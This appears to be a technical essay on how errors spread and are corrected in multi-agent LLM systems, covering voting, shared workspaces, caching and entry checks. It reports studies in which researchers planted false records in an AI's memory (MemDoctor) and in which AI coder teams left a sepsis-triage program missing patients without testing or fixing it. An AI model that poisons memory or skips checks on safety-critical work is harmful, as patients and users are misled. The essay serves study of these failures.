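| Lin: Cursor's planners and workers | Code that hundreds of agents edit | Editable workspace, with a tree of tasks | Very large software projects | Company report |

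Isolated calls did best when a short question could contain everything a worker needed. Access by reference helped most when the input was too long for one context, and subcalls helped further when almost every part of that input needed a judgment. Workers on both kinds of task mainly read or calculate. Two agents searching different websites, for example, can't interfere with each other's work, so they lose little by working separately.

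Companies turned to shared, editable records for software, where the workers' output has to fit together in one product. Cognition and Cursor disagree about how many agents should write at once, but both found that unrestricted editing caused problems. Project size may explain part of the disagreement. In a codebase of 1,000 files, most workers can edit parts that nobody else is changing, while the choices of agents building a small game constantly affect one another.

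Conflicts between agents' changes are also easier to detect in software than in many other tasks. If one agent's change breaks another's work, the program often fails to run or fails an automatic test. A shared history or legal analysis has no such test. If one agent changes the account of who signed the loan, the paragraphs that relied on the old account still read well, so the other agents may not notice the conflict.

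## How errors spread and how they are corrected

The harm a mistake does depends on how many workers it reaches. It can spread by reading, when workers rely on a wrong entry and carry the error into their own work. It can also spread by overwriting, when a worker takes a correct entry that others have used, and may use again, and makes it wrong.

If the shared list of characters in the novel wrongly states that the father signed for the loan, every worker who consults it starts from a false fact. Even if one worker corrects the entry to say that the brother forged the signature, another who has seen only page 150 may change it back. Workers who used the corrected entry then hold conclusions that contradict the list, and workers who consult it later repeat the mistake.

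### Which design opens which channel

| Design | Spreading by reading | Spreading by overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only tree | A wrong answer reaches the caller and the workers above her, unless the system reuses answers | Impossible |
| Immutable pointers | A wrong text reaches everyone who opens a pointer to it | Impossible, because a worker can only write a new text |
| Editable workspaces | A wrong entry reaches everyone who uses it | Possible at every revision |

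An answer-only tree loses part of its protection against spreading errors once the system stores and reuses answers. With caching, the first answer to a question goes to every later worker who asks it in the same words, so an error that would have harmed one branch can harm every branch that reuses the answer. Distillation spreads errors more widely because one model handles every call. If that model has learned to treat every signature as genuine, all branches share the habit, however they word their questions. The next round of training takes its targets from a team that relies on the same model, so the habit can persist across rounds.

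Errors that spread by reading are hard to notice. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in the notes that an AI system keeps during a long dialogue and later uses to answer questions. The rate of wrong answers was 43 percentage points higher with these altered records than with harmless control edits. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the alterations were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the altered record. When the researchers asked the model to diagnose these cases without feedback, it detected no error in two thirds of them. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the step that produced the answer, because the record seemed to support that answer. The test covered only 20 scenes and one mid-sized model, but the difficulty is general, because checking a worker's reasoning will not reveal the error if she reasoned correctly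 from a false record.

### One error per hundred calls

If each call in the 111-call tree for the novel has an independent 1% chance of error, and any error ruins the final answer, the chance of a correct final answer is 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33%.

One reason to start by assuming that any error is fatal is that, as *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out, the workers under one caller handle different parts of the task, so adding workers adds no spare copies of any part. If the answer needs every part, an error in one makes the answer wrong. The assumption is still harsh, since a careless reply about page 200 would usually do no harm.

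Designers can add the spare copies deliberately by putting each question to three workers and taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. Even if wrong voters always agree, this happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. About 97% of runs then have no wrong majority answers, but each run takes 333 calls.

Voting cannot correct an error that all the voters have read. If every page worker also consults one shared entry that is wrong 1% of the time, then in those runs all the voters reason from the same false statement. No number of votes can therefore raise the share of clean runs above 99%. With ten such entries, the limit is about 90%. The remedy is to vote on each shared entry before any worker uses it, which takes very little computation because all the workers use the same copy.

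| Set-up | Calls | Runs without an error |
|---|---|---|
| One worker per call | 111 | 33% |
| Best of three | 333 | 97% |
| Best of five | 555 | 99.9% |
| Best of five, plus one shared entry by a single worker | 556 | 98.9% |
| Best of five, plus one shared entry by best of three | 558 | 99.9% |

The first search through the novel with pointers took 2,402 decisions without caching and 309 with it. At an error rate of 1% per decision, a run of 2,402 decisions would almost never be free of errors, whereas about 4% of the cached runs would be. The program reuses nine of its cached decisions on every page, so an error in one of them could affect the whole search. Taking five votes on each of the nine would add only 36 decisions. The errors that can spread furthest through a cache also take the least work to guard against, provided somebody knows which entries are reused most.

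### Voting through a million steps

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried voting on a much longer task, the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that errs once in 1,000 moves would, on average, fail after about 1,000 moves.

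In each call of the experiment, the worker received the general strategy, the position of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The experiment was a chain of answer-only calls that passed the whole state of the puzzle along as text.

At every step the program kept asking until one reply had *k* more votes than any other. If a worker is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

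1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

Meyerson and colleagues set *k* to 3 and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model even at the time. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step.

The same rule would suit the novel's tree better than a fixed panel of three. If 1% of votes are wrong and the required lead is two, each call in the original tree would take 2.04 votes on average, for a total of about 227 calls. About 99% of runs would be clean.

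This result depends on small steps. If one worker made 100 moves with a 1% chance of error at each, she would get the whole sequence right only 37% of the time, and two voters would rarely agree on all of it. By the paper's calculations, the cost of a reliable result grows exponentially with the number of steps each worker handles.

Two features of the puzzle suited it to voting. First, every step has one right answer, so the program could count votes by exact match. If three workers explained why a character burned a letter, they might all be right in different words, and somebody would have to judge whether their answers agreed. Second, the strategy was known in advance. Every voter read the same description of it, and a mistake there would have led them all to the same wrong move. The researchers chose this set-up to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. They also tried letting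 workers vote on how to split a problem, and reported promising early results on multiplying long numbers.

### When the voters make the same mistake

Voting removes errors that workers make independently, such as a slip in copying, but not errors on questions that nearly every worker gets wrong. If one question in 1,000 is of this kind, at most about 89% of the runs of a 111-call tree will be free of error, however many votes are taken.

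Even in the Tower of Hanoi, errors coincided on some steps. Two test runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves had no errors in common. Over the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. Meyerson and colleagues found that replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter replies. They discarded overlong and badly formatted replies instead of trying to extract answers from them, which removed many of the coinciding errors.

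On questions that call for judgment, shared errors are far more common:

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of them had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.
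- Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, proved that under a standard model of shared errors, a majority vote has an error rate that no number of voters can push to zero. They fitted the model to 174,384 votes by 28 language models. It predicted the losses of committees on new items better than a model that assumed independent errors.

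These panels combined different models. HCH consists of copies of one worker with the same knowledge and blind spots, so their errors on hard questions probably coincide even more.

In the novel's answer-only run, the worker with pages 10 to 12 replied that nobody at the family dinner mentions a letter. Voting would not have helped, because the question was at fault and other workers would have given the same reasonable answer. Voting also needs a cache that lets repeat questions through, since otherwise each repeat would return the first worker's answer.

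### Comparing answers before combining them

A worker who reads several replies together may notice that they conflict, and this safeguard takes fewer calls than asking every question three times. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if *n* workers handle separate parts of a task and somebody merely joins the results, the team fails at most *n* times as often as one worker. The bound is lower if a central worker sees all the outputs and detects some of the errors. In the 111-call tree, 67% of runs fail, which is 67 times the 1% error rate of a single call. If workers higher up caught half of all errors, 57% of runs would be free of errors instead of 33%.

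Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how useful such comparison is in practice. They ran single agents and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, from financial analysis to software repair, with the same tools and the same total token budget.

| Arrangement | How the answers come together | Tasks solved | "Trace-level" error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
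| One agent | No combining needed | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent team | A program joins the outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Centralised team | A lead agent assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised team | The agents debate and reach a consensus | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid team | A lead agent, plus some exchange between the others | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The factors in the last column are estimates, drawn from the records of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of failure rates, since no team can fail 17 times as often as an agent that already fails on 53% of its tasks. The independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as one agent. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for the other differences between teams, the factor estimated from run records no longer had a detectable effect on success.

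Independent teams, whose outputs nobody compared, did clearly worse, and centralised teams, in which a lead agent checked the work, made up the loss. The checks helped most with errors of omission, where an agent ignored a fact that the task had already established. The rate of these errors was 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. On average, though, centralised teams did no better than a single agent, because the checks used tokens from a fixed total budget. Results also varied widely by task. Centralised teams did 81% better than the single agent in financial analysis, which splits into separate lines of research, and 50% worse at planning in which each step depends on the one before.

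The independent teams isolated their workers more completely than an answer-only tree does, since a tree has merging workers who read the replies. But a merging worker can catch only errors that are visible in those replies. For example, neither "No, a family dinner" nor "Yes, the father signed for a loan" looks wrong when the two are read together.

### What revising does to a correct entry

In the editable-workspace design, workers correct errors by revising, and every revision is also a chance to introduce an error. Suppose a revision breaks a right entry with probability *a* and mends a wrong one with probability *r*. If an entry is wrong with probability *w* before a revision, then afterwards it is wrong with probability

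*w*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)*a*.

After many revisions, the chance that an entry is wrong settles at *a*/(*a* + *r*), whatever the starting point, where *a* is the chance that a reviser breaks a right entry and *r* is the chance that a reviser fixes a wrong one. With *a* = 1% and *r* = 20%, that is 4.8%. An entry written once with a 1% chance of error and never revised is therefore more reliable than one that workers keep revising, even though each reviser is 20 times as likely to fix a wrong entry as to break a right one.

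Nearly all the entries a reviser sees are right, so she has many more chances to break an entry than to fix one. Endless revision beats a single careful writer with a 1% error rate only if *r*, the chance of fixing a wrong entry, is more than 99 times *a*, the chance of breaking a right one. If *r* is 20%, *a* must be below about one in 500.

The result changes if first drafts are poor. An early definition in an unfamiliar subject might be wrong 30% of the time, and revision would then lower that figure towards 4.8%. In Ought's proposal every workspace begins with the reply "I don't know", so the first few revisions have no correct answer to spoil. The formula suggests that workers should revise freely at the start and less often as an entry becomes reliable, whereas Ought's simplest scheme cycles through all the workspaces endlessly. Ought saw that the chance of a failure somewhere grows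 with the number of calls, and thought that persistent workspaces might help to correct errors, but asked whether anyone could describe the relation more precisely. On this simple model, persistent workspaces can reduce the error rate only to *a*/(*a* + *r*).

Language models have broken entries more often than one might expect. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They told a model, for example, to split a ledger into one file per expense category, then told a fresh session to merge the files. A perfect editor would restore the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing reference answers.

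After 20 such edits, the three strongest models had lost an average of 25% of the content, and all 19 models had lost about 50% on average. In a longer test, the best of four models had preserved less than 60% of the original after 100 edits, and its score was still dropping. A model would leave a document almost intact for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points in a single one, and these rare failures accounted for about 80% of the loss. Weaker models mostly deleted material, which a reader might notice, while the strongest mostly altered it.

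The set-up is close to the worst case for the formula. Each session saw only the current version, so it could not restore what an earlier session had lost, and *r* was practically zero. The models date from March 2026 or before, and later ones probably do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 within 16 months. A pointer to the previous version, which Patchwork provides, would also let a reviser compare the two versions.

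Simultaneous edits can also break a correct entry, because an agent may overwrite a change it has never seen. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, notes that shared stores for agents have the same well-known problems as replicated databases. Cursor requires an agent to have read the latest version before it writes. This prevents the most obvious of these cases, but an agent can still read the latest version and then make it worse.

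### Permission to correct is not enough

The rate at which errors are corrected, *r*, depends on whether anyone tries to correct them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of nine that shared one workspace. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could all edit the files. The main task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

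With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Transcripts of the runs suggested that this was because teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it once they knew. The single agent's average advantage across the models was 24 points, which shrank to 4 once the researchers allowed for these three behaviours.

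Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. A group chat helped some models. Requiring reviewers to approve each piece of work made no reliable difference, even when they were told to look for dangers to patients. Telling every coder to fix any safety problem anywhere made no reliable difference either. The best approach was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The team then did about as well as a single agent.

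All eight coders had access to the shared files and could have fixed the program from the start, but each kept to its own part. Relay had a related problem because players inherited bugs from strangers and had little time or reason to look for them. A network of linked workspaces may need some workers whose only task is to look for errors in the work as a whole.

The evidence has limits. In a second task, a program for recommending news articles, the gap was between 3 and 17 points, and the three behaviours explained it less well. All the models came from Anthropic. The team also differed from the single agent in how it divided the work as well as in what it shared, so the comparison changed several things at once.

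### What a correction costs

Suppose somebody finds that the worker with pages 199 to 201 misread a sentence. In the answer-only tree, the repair takes three calls: one to reread the pages, one to merge the replies for that part of the book, and one to write the final answer. The other 108 replies can be kept, because none of those workers saw the mistake.

Suppose instead that all 100 page workers consulted a shared list of characters, and its entry for the brother was wrong. All 100 have to reread their pages, and the 11 workers above them may have to redo their work, so the repair can take as many calls as the original run. With best of three at every call, the earlier repair takes 9 calls and this one can take 333.

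Two measures reduce the second figure. First, if a worker looks again and gives the same reply, nobody above her needs to do anything. When the new entry for the brother changes the reply for only one set of pages, the repair takes 100 + 1 + 1 = 102 calls. Second, the system can record who opened which entry. If the list holds each character behind a separate pointer, and only 12 page workers opened the pointer for the brother, the repair takes 12 + 1 + 1 = 14 calls.

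This is the principle of self-adjusting computation, which Ought hoped its stale marks would reproduce. It works less smoothly with people and language models than with ordinary programs, because a worker who rereads the same page may word the same conclusion differently, and an exact comparison would count this as a change. The new wording then sets off needless work higher up, and each extra visit is another chance to introduce an error. Ought suggested that software might learn to recognise when two questions in ordinary language mean the same thing, and the same software could filter out replies that have only been reworded.

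Patchwork can't show exactly which workers an error has reached, because it keeps every workspace but doesn't record which pointers each worker unlocked. Anyone who repairs an entry therefore has to assume that every worker who held a pointer to it also read it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a commercial service, MemClaw, that keeps more of this information. It marks outdated entries as inactive instead of deleting them, and it records which entries workers derived from which others, so a false fact can be traced to everything built on it. MemClaw's developers ran the evaluation themselves.

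A checker also has to be able to trace the final answer back to the notes, and the notes back to the original pages. The model in *MemDoctor* missed planted errors because they were in the notes and the answers matched the notes. Pointers make this tracing possible in both the immutable and the editable design. In an answer-only tree, a checker can trace the answer back only to the replies, unless the outside program records every call.

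### Whether new questions can replace edits

Correcting an error in the immutable-pointer design means asking again with a pointer to the old tree of work attached. Ought singled out two cases as important: asking the same question with a larger budget, and asking it about a slightly different object.

When only the data has changed, caching already reuses most of the old work. Suppose page 12 contained a copying error and somebody supplies a corrected page. The two searches through the novel originally took 309 + 301 = 610 human decisions. When the program repeats them on the corrected book, almost every worker sees the same context as before, because the pages appear only as pointers, so the program reuses the stored action. People have to judge the new page twice, once for each search, and the worker at the top has to think again once she opens it. The old version of the book is still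 available, and nobody had to edit anything.

A reworded question is harder to handle. The new text changes every context that displays it, so the stored actions no longer match unless the question was behind a pointer. The workers who unroll the old tree have to decide which parts are still valid, and each sees only a small piece. If the question changes from what the father does on each page to who handles his signature, most of the old replies are true but useless, and establishing this may take as much work as rereading the pages.

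The two designs also differ in who learns of a correction. When a worker asks a new question, only that worker gets the right answer, whereas an editable workspace passes on every correction, sound or mistaken. Asking again therefore prevents errors from spreading through overwriting, but it leaves old errors in circulation longer.

A system can combine the two by storing every version of a text permanently and letting workers change only a label that shows which version is current. A bad revision then does harm while the label points to it, and anyone can undo it in one step because the earlier version still exists. MemClaw's inactive entries come close to this. This arrangement makes people more likely to correct the errors they notice, but it doesn't help them notice errors.

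### Checks at entry

Both channels include a step where a text enters the shared store. A check at that step protects every later reader and takes the same work whether ten workers use the entry or ten thousand. It can also block harmful revisions. If a test rejects 95% of the harmful revisions in the earlier example and accepts all the good ones, *a* falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the long-run share of wrong entries falls from 4.8% to about 0.25%.

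Machine-checked mathematics has the strictest check of this kind. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. In its main shared library, Mathlib, new proofs rely on old ones, often through long chains, and a proof can enter only if Lean accepts every step. When somebody revises a definition, the proofs that depend on it have to pass again before the change goes in, so Lean catches a revision that breaks another person's work before anyone uses it. The repair can still be large, since a change to a basic definition may affect thousands of later results, but the computer finds all the places that need fixing.

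Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but it cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. A subtly wrong definition can pass, and correct proofs can then build on it, much as every step in the novel was sound but the question was wrong. People therefore still review definitions before they enter the library.

Software tests are weaker checks than Lean's, but they still catch many errors. In the study by Laban and colleagues, 17 of the 19 models kept Python files intact through all 20 edits, while most other kinds of document were badly damaged. The models could not run tests during the main experiment. The researchers suggest that models do best in fields where a program can verify results, because developers can train them against such checks.

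A check catches only the errors its test can detect. In the sepsis study, too, coders needed a reviewer's approval to finish a task, but the programs still missed patients. Reviewers who are copies of the coders are likely to overlook the same things.

Claims about a novel can't be tested automatically. The nearest substitute is to require every entry to include a pointer to the page that supports it, and to have a fresh worker check the entry against that page before anyone else may use it. This takes one extra call per entry. For the entry "the father signed for a large loan", the worker would open page 150 and find only a moneylender saying so. The entry would have to be changed to "a moneylender says the father signed", which would give the next worker who saw it a reason to ask whether the claim was true.
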